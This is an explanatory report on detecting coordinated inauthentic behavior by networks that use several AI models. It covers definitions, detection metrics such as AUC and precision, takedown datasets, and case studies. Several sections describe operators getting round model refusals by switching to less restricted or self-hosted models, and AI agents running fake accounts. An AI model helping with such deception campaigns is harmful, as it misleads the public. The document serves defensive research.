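# Detecting coordinated inauthentic behavior when content comes from many AI models

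## What coordinated inauthentic behavior is and how detectors are scored

In coordinated inauthentic behavior, networks of accounts or pages work together under false identities to mislead people. Facebook introduced the term in 2018, and other platforms and most researchers have since adopted it. In a typical case, a state contractor or a firm for hire runs a few dozen fake profiles, gives each one an invented character, and has them all push one message so that it looks like the view of many unconnected people. A campaign is one operator's coordinated accounts and their posts. An organic account is any account outside the campaign that an investigator is looking for.

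Copied text used to be one of the easier ways to find a campaign, since strangers rarely write the same sentence. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can word one message a thousand different ways. An operator can also mix models from several companies with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company monitoring their use. Every influence network in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) used generative AI in some form. Whether investigators can still link the accounts depends on the kind of evidence they use.

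### Deceptive identity, whatever the content

Meta defines coordinated inauthentic behavior as networks "working together to mislead people using false identities". The definition has two conditions, joint action and a deceptive identity, and neither concerns what the accounts post. Meta removes such networks regardless of their message or whether they are foreign or domestic.

When Facebook updated its rules, Nathaniel Gleicher, then its head of cybersecurity policy, wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) that most of what these campaigns share is not provably false and would be acceptable political speech if it came from real people. Columbia Journalism Review quoted Facebook's observation that campaigns also reuse genuine posts to build an audience, and that real people share memes without knowing that an influence operation made them. A rule based on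 content would therefore miss many campaign accounts and catch many people who had no part in a campaign.

The term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" (CIB) came out of the 2016 US presidential election, during which the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran fake American accounts on several platforms. Before that election, platforms generally had no clear policy against such operations and no team in charge of stopping them (François and douek, 2021, *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*). Facebook's security staff published a white paper on the problem in April 2017. The term first appeared on July 31, 2018, in *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (Gleicher, 2018), which announced the removal of eight Pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts. According to François and douek, Facebook had considered "coordinated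 inauthentic activity" but decided CIB was a better acronym than CIA.

Meta has since changed the definition. The 2019 version made fake accounts "central to the operation"; *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the original. Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy reserves the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for particularly sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta has dropped an earlier requirement that the operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate".

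This matters for separating coordinated inauthentic behavior from spam. *Removing Additional Inauthentic Activity from Facebook* (Gleicher and Rodriguez, October 2018) described the removal of 559 Pages and 251 accounts, many of which used fake profiles to post the same clickbait in dozens of groups and send readers to pages full of advertisements. The motive was mostly money, though the clickbait was increasingly political. Two years later, Gleicher's *Inauthentic Behavior Report* acknowledged that such networks can look like political influence operations at first glance. Spammers and propagandists both coordinate accounts, so a detector that looks only for coordination will flag both, and a person has to sort them. With the public-debate condition gone, the sorting probably depends on how central the false identities are and how hard the operators work to hide.

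An account can be a bot, meaning that software runs it, without being inauthentic or coordinated. Some bots identify themselves as bots and do useful work, and many deceptive accounts are run by people. Mannocci and colleagues warn that researchers who use a "bot score" as a proxy for inauthenticity therefore get both false positives and false negatives. A deceptive bot that acts alone is also not coordinated.

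Open campaigning is coordinated but not inauthentic. Fundraising and grassroots organizing depend on coordination, as Gleicher and Rodriguez acknowledged, but those groups are upfront about who they are. In June 2020, teenagers organized on TikTok to reserve seats at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and leave them empty. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted on this, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not try to mislead Facebook's users. Arab Spring protesters are a harder case because they coordinated and also concealed their identities, to escape government surveillance. Mannocci and colleagues class them as inauthentic but harmless. They differ from a harmful campaign only in their reason for hiding who they were, which a detector cannot observe.

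### Four kinds of signal and who can see them

Investigators can observe four kinds of signals: text, timing, network and infrastructure. Text signals cover the words, meaning and style of posts. Timing signals cover posting times and account creation dates. Researchers disagree about how close together two actions must be to count as joint; the studies that Mannocci and colleagues surveyed use windows from one second to one week.

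Network signals come from how accounts interact with other accounts and with shared material, including whom they follow and reply to, what they repost and which links they spread. Two accounts that have never interacted can still be connected if both keep reposting the same obscure posts, and this shared reposting is the signal researchers use most. Infrastructure signals include internet addresses, devices, payment methods and the web domains that posts link to. Operators know these can expose them, and Meta described an Iranian network that took care to leave few infrastructure overlaps.

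A platform can see all four on its own service, including the technical records it never publishes. Meta attributes its recent removals to a combination of behavioral signals, technical indicators and network analysis. Meta can see much less of what the same operator does on Telegram or X.

Unlike the platform, an AI company can see a customer's instructions, the text its model returns, and the customer's account and payment records. It does not usually see where the text ends up. If an operator splits the work evenly among three companies' models, each company has about a third of the drafts. None of them has a record of text that the operator generates with an open-weight model on its own computer.

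Outside researchers work from public posts. Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024), in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, gathered about six million posts from X, 4.3 million Telegram messages and 46,000 Facebook posts from May and June 2024, and looked for accounts that shared the same links or published very similar text. Public posts give researchers good access to text, fair access to timing and public interactions, and almost no access to infrastructure. The exceptions include web domains, which anyone can look up, and the third-party apps through which accounts post, which *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) examines. Access is also shrinking, since CrowdTangle, the Meta tool that supplied the Facebook posts, no longer exists.

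### What the scores mean

Most detectors score each account, or each pair of accounts, by how suspicious it looks. An investigator picks a cut-off and flags everything above it. The published measures count the resulting mistakes in different ways.

In a hypothetical population of 200 accounts, ten belong to a campaign. An investigator flags the 20 accounts with the highest scores, and eight of those are campaign accounts.

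| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign accounts | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Organic accounts | 12 | 178 | 190 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign, here 8 of 20, or 40%. Recall is the share of the campaign's accounts that the detector flagged, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of organic accounts that the detector flagged, here 12 of 190, or about 6%. Even at that low rate, most of the flagged accounts are organic. Accuracy is misleading here because the detector is right about 186 of 200 accounts, or 93%, while a detector that flagged nobody would score 95%.

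All of these numbers depend on the cut-off. To avoid choosing one, researchers often report AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a detector scores a random campaign account above a random organic one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. AUC is a useful summary of the whole ranking, but it can badly mislead readers who take it as a measure of accuracy at the top of the list.

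For example, suppose a detector ranks the same 200 accounts and puts the 12 organic accounts first, perhaps because they belong to a fan club whose members repost everything together. The ten campaign accounts follow in places 13 to 22, and the other 178 organic accounts come after them. Flagging the top 20 gives the table above. Each campaign account outranks 178 of the 190 organic ones, so the AUC is 178/190, or 0.94. An investigator who starts at the top will open 12 organic accounts before reaching a campaign account, even though most readers would call a detector with that AUC excellent.

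AUC can rise without any improvement at the top of the list. It gives equal weight to every pair of one coordinated and one organic account, and most pairs include an organic account ranked too low for anyone to review. Suppose a researcher adds 1,800 more organic accounts, people who post about gardening twice a month, and all of them rank at the bottom. The AUC rises to 0.99, but the top 20 accounts stay the same.

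Precision has a weakness too, because it depends on how common campaign accounts are in the population, which varies enormously between test collections. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) lists 5,902 campaign accounts and 37,232 controls for Iran, or about one campaign account in seven, but 29 campaign accounts and 19,481 controls for Qatar, or about one in 670. Precision measured on the Iranian accounts would not predict precision on the Qatari ones, let alone on a whole platform, where the share is usually smaller still.

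### Where the labels come from

Filling in the table requires knowing which accounts belong to the campaign, and operators do not disclose this. Mannocci and colleagues list the scarcity of labeled data as one of the field's main obstacles. Many researchers run their method, read what the flagged accounts did, and judge whether it looks like coordination. Cinus and colleagues had no list of known campaign accounts for the 2024 election, so their paper calls an account "organic" if their method did not flag it.

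Researchers usually score detectors against platform takedowns, which stand in for confirmed cases of coordination. In October 2018, Twitter, now X, opened a public archive of operations that it attributed to governments or state-linked actors. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024) adds control accounts to this kind of data, from people who used some of the same hashtags, and much recent testing relies on the combined datasets. For example, *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) uses nine of them, containing 152,000 accounts, about 10,000 of which belonged to campaigns. The paper states that it assumes these accounts were coordinated because a platform attributed them to an operation.

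Takedowns include only what the platform caught and chose to publish, so the total number of campaigns is unknown. François and douek report that by the end of August 2021, Facebook had disclosed 157 campaigns, Google 65, Twitter 38 and Reddit three. The counts differ partly because the platforms used different definitions. Twitter's archive left out operations that it could not tie to a state, and companies usually publish only a total for networks they classify as spam. Google and Twitter disclosed activity by Spamouflage, a pro-Beijing propaganda network, while Reddit reviewed similar material on its own service and decided that it broke no rules. Twitter also had to correct its attribution of 228 accounts, which it had first linked to Russia and later to Venezuela.

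Errors in the evaluation data can make a detector's scores too high or too low. Recall is too high when uncaught campaigns are missing from the count, because it then measures only the share of already-caught accounts that the new method catches again. Precision can be too low because, as *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* warns, if a cryptocurrency spammer's accounts are hidden among the controls and a detector correctly flags them, the evaluation counts them as false positives. The controls also tend to be more active than ordinary users, and their active days match poorly with those of the campaign accounts, so a detector might score well by relying on when accounts post rather than on which accounts work together.

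Researchers can avoid relying on labels by simulating a campaign, because they then know which accounts belong to it. Some now use language models to play both the campaign accounts and the ordinary users. Mannocci and colleagues consider this work still limited in scale, and the simulated operator's tactics are limited by the imagination of the researcher who designed it.

Much of the takedown data is also old, dating from before chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022. People wrote or copied most campaign posts before then, so a high score on this data is weak evidence about how a detector would handle a campaign that uses several models. How well a signal holds up depends on why the accounts resemble each other. If one person or one model wrote for both accounts, the resemblance can disappear when the operator brings in a second model. Accounts may also look alike because one operator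 runs them on the same schedule and machines, which a change of model does not by itself affect. This distinction does not line up neatly with the four kinds of signal, because a post's text can reflect both its writer and the operator. Style comes from whoever or whatever wrote the post, but the operator chooses the narrative, the claim that a campaign repeats in different words.

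## How recent campaigns have used AI models

A campaign can contain output from several models because its operator gives different accounts different models, passes one post through several models in turn, uses one model for text and another for pictures, or moves to a new model after losing access to the old one. One published investigation identified two text models used one after the other in the same campaign. Others describe operators who wrote with one company's model and probably made their images or video with another's. No public report appears to show a campaign running different text models on different accounts at the same time. That would be the hardest case for an investigator, because posts from two accounts on the same afternoon would come from different models.

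Campaigns that use several models may be more common than the documented cases suggest. Investigators mostly learn which model a campaign used from an error message left in its content by mistake, or from the AI company that supplied the model. Either source usually reveals only one model. Neither would reveal a second model that ran on the operator's own computer and made no obvious mistakes.

### From leaked refusals to synthetic people

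In mid-2023, researchers uncovered an early network of over a thousand bots promoting cryptocurrency scams on Twitter. They named it fox8, after one of the fake news sites it advertised. One of the researchers recalls in The Conversation's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs* that the programmers had failed to catch occasional posts in which ChatGPT refused a request and cited OpenAI's content policy. These posts gave the network away because they were clearly written by AI and identified OpenAI's model as the source.

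Operators have since moved well beyond text. Meta found generative AI in every network in its August 2026 report, though sometimes it was only a profile photo. The company also identified three trends and said that behavioral detection still works against them.

Meta uses the term "full-stack synthetic persona" for an invented character whose face, biography, videos and published work all come from AI. A Russian network of 24 Facebook and Instagram accounts and Pages built several of these around a nonexistent think tank, the "International Burke Institute". Its supposed analysts and former officials had AI-generated portraits and spoke to the camera in matching videos, and the operators planted research papers by fictitious authors on real academic hosting sites. Investigators can sometimes trace a stolen photograph to its owner, but they can't do this with a generated face. Only about 200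 accounts followed the network's Pages and about 200 followed its Instagram accounts, despite about $6,400 in advertising.

Campaigns are also increasingly automated. A commercial operation in Israel, probably working for several clients, connected clusters of fake accounts to one AI platform's API to produce comments tailored to each post. The comments made the operation's main accounts look popular, and its operators called the arrangement "Mother-Child". Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, four Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts.

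Another trend is AI-generated video, which Meta found in Russian and Iranian networks and in the work of firms for hire. A network aimed at Armenia's June 2026 election made videos whose characters matched the AI-generated faces in its profile photos. Matching them would previously have taken considerable manual work. Meta's analysts could still tell most of the AI video they reviewed from real footage.

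Meta does not name the models in these cases. It found the Burke Institute network after receiving information from OpenAI, which suggests that the operators used ChatGPT for some of the work. The source of the faces and videos is unknown. The August report is therefore good evidence that AI use has become normal, but it is of little help in estimating how many models a typical campaign uses.

AI can also contribute to a campaign without writing its posts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Turkish technology company that used Claude, Anthropic's model, to build and run a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, with dashboards that controlled about a thousand fake X accounts. Claude also rewrote articles for the platform's fake news site. Investigators might be able to trace those articles to Claude from their text, but they can't tell from a fake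 "like" which model helped write the software behind it.

### Moving from one text model to another

The clearest case of one campaign using two text models dates from 2024. In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) examined at least 686 accounts on X that had posted more than 130,000 times. The accounts posed as American conservatives and replied to real users, mostly to support Donald Trump and other Republican candidates. They also posted replies about sports, probably as camouflage.

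On May 7, 2024, one of the accounts told Senator Sherrod Brown that it was "an AI language model trained by OpenAI". From June, leaked text in the posts instead named Dolphin, a model tuned to apply fewer restrictions than most, and sometimes included notes on how the reply had followed the user's instructions. A few posts promised that no kittens would be harmed, which matched instructions that Dolphin's creator had published on a blog to discourage the model from refusing requests.

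The evidence for Dolphin is strong, because the model's name and its published instructions both appeared in the posts. The evidence for OpenAI is much weaker. Linvill and Warren quote one reply, and some open-weight models also name OpenAI as their maker because their developers trained them on ChatGPT's answers, so the network may have run on an open-weight model from the start. It is also unclear why the operator switched. Output rose sharply from mid-June, which might reflect a cheaper or more compliant model, but the first presidential debate was also approaching.

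If the operator did switch models, the accounts would still be easier to link than if the operator had used several models at the same time. All the accounts probably used the same model in any given week, so the style of posts from the same week could link them. Comparing one account's posts from May with another's from July might not reveal the link.

Bans can push an operator to another company's models. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed earlier that year was the work of the same actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI did not show that the same accounts posted text from both companies' models.

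Anthropic found that one person had used Claude to write tweets in batches of exactly 50, meant to sound like spontaneous praise for Kenya's energy minister. Anthropic began investigating after OpenAI tipped it off about a repeat offender on OpenAI's service, so this person had probably used both companies' models. They also used the same template to promote Kenyan retail brands.

Operators also change models when one refuses to help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later had ChatGPT edit status reports which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports described a much larger effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and mostly Chinese AI models running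 on the organization's own machines. These figures come from the user's own reports, and an official reporting to superiors has reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI did find online activity consistent with some of the tactics.

Other operators have avoided commercial providers. CopyCop is a Russian network of fake local news sites, very likely run by John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from Russian military intelligence. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted about 300 CopyCop sites created or exposed that year. The network rewrites articles from real news outlets, very likely using modified versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 run on its own servers.

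CopyCop could be a second example of a campaign with two text models, but the evidence is inconsistent. The report's key findings list two modified versions of Llama that the network is likely using, but according to the detailed analysis it is probably using one or the other. One article contained a leftover sentence giving the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023, and Dougan had publicly mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama, so the analysts picked the two most popular models that fit both clues. This is a reasonable way to make a shortlist, but it cannot show that both models were in use. Both also descend from the same original model, so their writing may be harder to tell apart than that of models from two different companies.

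CopyCop's sites published several replies in which the network's modified model asked for clarification instead of rewriting the article. Recorded Future notes that removing a model's restrictions can make it worse at following instructions.

### Text from one model, pictures from another

The best-documented example of mixing text and image tools is a Bangladeshi operation that Anthropic shut down in 2026. One person in Gaibandha District rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news in Bengali that promoted the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, and attacked its rivals. A custom program requested 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions, which would fit about 100 runs of the program.

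Claude could not generate images, so Anthropic concluded that the operator had probably taken the image descriptions to other companies' models. Anthropic saw the requests for these descriptions but not what the operator did with them. Other software then turned the material into audio and video for Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, aimed at rural viewers with limited literacy. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but could not identify every channel that had published the output.

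The operator spread requests over the 29 accounts, which Anthropic connected to one person, but the text still came from Claude, so the accounts did not add variety to the writing. Other models probably produced the pictures and voices. An investigator working from YouTube would hear Claude's text spoken over images from another source, and would have to transcribe it before comparing the writing.

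OpenAI has seen the same division of labor in a probable Russian operation, which used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed to be meant for other companies' models. Other operators have used one company's product for both text and images. In June 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind two campaigns that had used ChatGPT for posts, comments and political cartoons, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). One of the campaigns blamed AI data centers for rising electricity prices in the United States. As more companies offer text, images and video in one product, operators may combine different companies' models less often, although bans and refusals give them a reason to continue.

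### Several text models at once

An operator could pass one post through two text models, but nobody seems to have caught one doing it. OpenAI has warned that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work, but its main example concerns planning, reporting and posting, and does not follow a single post from draft to publication. The closest case is the Kenyan one, in which the operator often gave Claude existing tweets and asked it to make them sound more human. Anthropic does not report who or what wrote the drafts. The published tweets would carry traces of two models if ChatGPT wrote the drafts, but not if a person did.

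A campaign might also use several models without anyone planning it. Meta reports that influence operations increasingly hand work to freelancers and contractors in other countries, who may each use whichever chatbot they prefer. Anthropic found a group that sold discounted access to Claude while secretly sending customers' requests to a different model, so a buyer could not have known which model wrote the replies. No report connects that reseller to an influence campaign, though Anthropic found influence operators reaching Claude through third-party services that hid their IP addresses.

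Some operators now keep their instructions in files that a model reads at the start of every session. In an operation that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, at least four people shared an AI agent that stored banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts. These files are plain text, so an operator could give the same one to another company's model. The style of the posts might change, but they would probably still use the same sources and avoid the same words.

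Two recent networks were large enough that an investigator might expect them to use a mix of AI models, but in both cases the evidence points to one model. A New York Times investigation revealed the first in September 2026, and The Jerusalem Post summarized it in *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). The investigation traced fake accounts to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. These groups and firms had used open-weight Chinese models to build agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks without constant instructions. Hundreds of agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false information about politics. US officials said this was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign.

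One of the Israeli firms was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. It built its agents on DeepSeek and ran about 1,000 working accounts, which posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli elections. Co-founder Maor Sellek said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, most of which were not operational, and that the agents had little success boosting engagement with their comments. He described the work as "defensive research and testing" to understand how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, and said IntelEye does not run influence campaigns.

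Posting on both sides would fit an experiment, an attempt to inflame an argument, or work for more than one client, so the posts alone cannot show the company's purpose. That purpose makes little difference for detection, but it could matter a great deal to whoever decides what to do about the company.

Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes the other network, at least 400 accounts on X that praised members of the second Trump administration. Alethea, a company that investigates online manipulation, coined the name from "copypasta", internet slang for a block of text that people paste repeatedly. Posts about one subject had the same sentiment and often the same adjectives, but slightly different wording. Replies about the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, kept calling her "honest" and "transparent". Alethea reported that this variation made the network harder to detect than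 one that copied posts. A single model could probably produce enough variation to have this effect.

The accounts posted only replies, about 390 a day in total over 90 days. Each account averaged roughly one short post a day, which gives an investigator little text for identifying the writer. Alethea relied more on how the accounts behaved. Most had been created in batches on the same dates, some shared profile pictures, and they posted mainly during working hours on weekdays.

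The evidence for which model the campaign used is a single error message. Alethea tried prompts on several models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Llama. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash returned the same message word for word, though not every time, and Alethea called the match inconclusive. When Alethea asked Gemini where the message came from, it answered that the text sounded like a Google model's, but a chatbot's answer to that question is very weak evidence. The match suggests that Gemini wrote at least one post out of tens of thousands.

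Accounts in the network also contradicted each other. In July 2025, after the Justice Department said it would not release a "client list" of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, some accounts in a cluster of about 140 defended the decision while others attacked the attorney general and Trump. Alethea attributes the split to the models repeating views from the news and social media around them instead of following a script. Different models, or different instructions to one model, could also have produced it. Disagreement between accounts is therefore not good evidence that they use several models or that they are independent.

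### How much AI text is in circulation

Like takedown data, case reports cover only the campaigns that somebody caught, so they cannot show how common AI text is. In *Beyond speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in existing collections of disinformation. Their main source was a multilingual set of social media posts that matched claims checked by professional fact-checkers. They ran two detectors trained to separate AI text from human text, and counted a post as AI-written only if one detector was completely confident and the other did not completely disagree.

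The share of flagged posts rose from 0.93% in 2021 to 1.85% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Over the whole collection, it was highest in Polish (4.7%) and French (4.2%). In a separate sample of posts on X about the 2024 US election, the share rose from 0.44% in January to 2.39% in November, based on 8,700 to 10,000 posts per month. That sample covered election posts in general, so it measures how common AI text was in the debate, not how much of it was deceptive.

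Macko and colleagues concluded that AI had written or altered at least 1.7% of the fact-checked posts from 2023. They multiplied the 1.85% of posts that the detectors flagged by 93%, the detectors' lowest measured precision. But they measured precision on test collections in which about half or more of the texts were AI-written. AI text is far rarer among real posts, so precision there would be lower. On the test collection of social media posts, the detectors wrongly flagged about 1.1% of human texts. That is more than the entire share flagged in 2021, so nearly all of the 2021 flags could be false alarms.

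The increase from 2021 to 2023 is more informative than either year's percentage. Suppose every 2021 flag was a false alarm and human text triggered false alarms at the same rate in 2023. If the detectors caught between 50% and 99% of AI text, as they did on the test collections, AI would have written or altered between 0.9% and 1.9% of the 2023 posts. The published estimate falls within that range, so it may be about right, but it is not the minimum that Macko and colleagues took it to be.

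Macko and colleagues acknowledge that these data do not show significantly heavier use of AI for disinformation than for legitimate purposes. Among English news articles about US elections, the detectors flagged 3.27% of the fake articles and 2.61% of the real ones. Among fact-checked posts, they flagged 1.36% of those rated "false" and 0.76% of those rated "true", but the second figure represents only six of 786 posts.

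The low percentages in 2023 and 2024 are compatible with Meta's finding that every network used AI in 2026. Meta counted whole campaigns, while Macko and colleagues counted posts, many of which ordinary people had probably written or shared in good faith. Their data are also at least two years older. Their method cannot show how often campaigns mix models, because the detectors only separate human text from machine text.

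## Linking accounts through copied text, shared links and timing

Accounts run by one operator usually have more in common than the source of their text. They may promote the same article, reuse the same picture or post in the same minute. Researchers look for accounts whose recorded actions of this kind, called traces, overlap more than those of unrelated accounts should. This doesn't require knowing which AI model wrote the posts, so it is a sensible first check on a campaign that may use several.

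### From shared traces to clusters

Most current work builds on a method that Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, tested on Twitter. The idea is that independent people rarely match in many small details. For shared links, it works like this:

1. List which accounts shared which links.
2. Give each link a weight that shrinks as more accounts share it.
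3. Score every pair of accounts on how similar their weighted lists are.
4. Keep the strongest ties, for example the top 0.5% or 1%, and delete the rest.
5. Treat each group of accounts that is still connected as a possible campaign.

The result is a coordination network, a graph that connects accounts with unusually similar traces. An investigator can use any other trace in place of shared links without changing the remaining steps.

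The usual weighting is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which comes from text search. Researchers multiply the number of times an account shared a link by ln(N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the link. For example, if there are 1,000 accounts and none shares the same link twice, a link that three accounts shared has a weight of ln(1000/3), or 5.8. A front-page story that 500 accounts shared has a weight of ln(1000/500), or 0.69. A link that only one account shared has a weight of 6.9.

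Each account now has a list of weights, with a zero for every link it did not share. The usual score for a pair is the cosine similarity, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, divided by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The score is 0 if the accounts have no links in common and 1 if their lists match.

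Suppose two accounts have each shared five links, including the front-page story. A "rare" link here is one that three accounts shared, and any link that the two don't have in common appears in only one account.

| What the two accounts have in common | Similarity without weights | Similarity with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Four rare links and the front-page story | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Two rare links and the front-page story | 0.6 | 0.42 |
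| Only the front-page story | 0.2 | 0.003 |

In the bottom row, the front-page story contributes 0.69², or 0.48, to the sum of products, while the four unique links raise the denominator to about 191. Without weights, half of the 1,000 accounts would look somewhat alike because they had all shared that story.

Cosine similarity does not depend on how much an account posts. Two accounts that had each shared only the front-page story would score 1.0, the same as the pair with four rare links in common. Researchers therefore leave out accounts with little activity. In their study of the 2024 US election, Cinus and colleagues included only accounts that had shared at least ten different links. They also discarded links that appeared fewer than five times and the most common tenth of links.

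The cut-off in step 4 is a weak point because keeping a fixed percentage of pairs always leaves some ties, even in a population with no campaign. The 1,000 accounts in the illustration form 499,500 pairs. If every pair had some similarity, keeping the top 0.5% would leave about 2,500 ties. A campaign of 30 accounts could make up at most 435 of them. Pacheco and colleagues left a proper test of how much similarity chance would produce to later work, and *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* tries to provide one.

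The last step can also go wrong, since one mistaken tie can merge two unrelated groups. Later studies drop accounts with low eigenvector centrality, a measure that is high for accounts tied to many other well-connected accounts. Cinus and colleagues raised the cut-offs for ties and accounts together until the density of the sparsest remaining group rose sharply. Density is the share of a group's possible ties that exist. This cautious choice of cut-offs probably misses campaigns whose accounts overlap only loosely.

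Pacheco and colleagues tried five traces: usernames passed between accounts, images, hashtag sequences, retweets and posting times. Their cases included US elections, the Hong Kong protests, the Syrian civil war and cryptocurrency manipulation. They used hashtag sequences because accounts that paraphrase each other's text may still list the same hashtags in the same order. Their false positives included people who had clicked the same website's share button, which fills in the same text for everyone.

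### Copied text

*Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of copied text, shows how well copied text can link accounts and what kind of campaign it finds. The researchers had a full archive of the posts that X classified as Japanese between May 2024 and March 2026. They found about 1.07 million accounts in it that posted mainly in Chinese, which they recognized because the posts contained almost no kana, the phonetic characters that Japanese mixes with Chinese ones.

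They identified coordinated accounts by their repeated wordings, without building a network. A wording counted as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one of them had posted it more than three times. An account counted as coordinated if at least half of its posts used such wordings. This gave 734,173 coordinated accounts, or 68.9% of the total, and about 495 million posts. The exact cut-off for accounts made little difference, because most accounts posted either almost nothing but coordinated wordings or almost none.

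Before counting matching posts, Ichikawa and colleagues removed emoji, links, usernames, spaces and invisible characters, and shortened runs of repeated characters. The most common wording appeared in 65.6 million posts after this cleaning, but only 2,327 of those had matched exactly beforehand. A search for identical posts would have missed nearly all of them, though a few lines of code could remove the differences.

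When the researchers checked, X had suspended 96.8% of the coordinated accounts, compared with 22.0% of a sample of 57,200 other Chinese-language accounts. If that sample is representative, X had suspended about 73,000 of the other accounts, and the repeated-text rule had picked out about 91% of all the suspended accounts. X does not publish its reasons for suspending accounts, but it probably looks for repeated text too. If it does, the researchers and X were agreeing about the easiest accounts to catch, so the overlap is weaker evidence for the rule than it looks.

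The same rule flagged 10.7% of Japanese-language accounts in a single month, compared with 63.0% of Chinese-language accounts. Some of the flagged Japanese-language accounts are presumably harmless, since the rule would count "good morning" as coordinated wording if four people each posted it every day.

Only 0.038% of the coordinated accounts' posts were political. Nearly a quarter were attempts to get money from readers through investment offers, part-time job offers or fraud, and about 30% had no recognizable message. An investigator looking for influence operations would have to discard almost everything this method found. The political share could be higher elsewhere, since the study covered only Chinese-language accounts whose posts X had labeled as Japanese and would have missed a campaign run mainly in Japanese.

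Even these crude operators replaced their text regularly. During a surge in May and June 2025, 78% of the volume used wordings that had not existed in April, although many were variants of the same money-making pitch. A list of spam phrases would have gone out of date within weeks, but counting repetition afresh each month still worked because the operators also copied the new phrases across accounts.

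Ichikawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not detect coordination when the phrasing varies, as in AI-generated text. One language model can remove copied text by rewording every post, so adding a second model makes little difference. The only copied text left is accidental, such as leaked error messages.

### Shared links

Rewording a post does not change the address of the article it links to, no matter how many models do the rewording.

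Giglietto, Righetti and colleagues, in *It Takes a Village to Manipulate the Media*, looked for Facebook pages and groups that repeatedly shared the same political news stories almost simultaneously before Italy's 2018 general election and the 2019 European election. To set a time limit for "almost simultaneously", they took the 10% of stories whose second share came soonest after the first, measured how long each took to reach half of its total shares, and used the median of those times. They then kept only the pages and groups that had shared the same stories within that limit more than four times in 2018 and more than three times in 2019.

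This produced 24 networks with 82 members in 2018 and 92 networks with 606 members in 2019. Of these 116 networks, 73 had only two members. Some networks presented themselves as entertainment or gossip pages while sharing political news.

Coordinated sharing was strongly associated with unreliable content in the 2018 election, but the evidence for 2019 was mixed. In 2018, 39% of coordinated shares led to sites on Italian fact-checkers' blacklists, against 5% of other shares. In 2019, the figures were almost equal, at 4.87% and 4.53%. Yet coordinated pages were still much more likely to be on a list of problem pages from the campaign group Avaaz (6.8%, against 0.3% of other pages). Giglietto and colleagues suggest that the networks had changed tactics or that Facebook's new policies had taken effect, and they point out that new sites keep replacing those on the blacklists. It is hard to tell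 from these data whether the 2019 networks were less harmful or just used newer sites, especially since the data exclude networks that Facebook had already taken down.

The same group later automated the method in *A workflow to detect, monitor and update lists* (Giglietto, Marino and colleagues, 2023). For the 2022 Italian election, they began with 435 accounts that had shared the same links within 30 seconds of each other at least 26 times. Every six hours, a program collected the posts from these accounts that were performing unusually well and searched for other accounts spreading the same content at nearly the same time. In two months it found 66 political accounts and 554 others that were not on the original list. The program also looked for near-identical messages and pictures containing the same text, so it could catch some coordination that involved no links. A search that starts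 from known accounts is good at finding an old network's new accounts, but it may miss unrelated campaigns.

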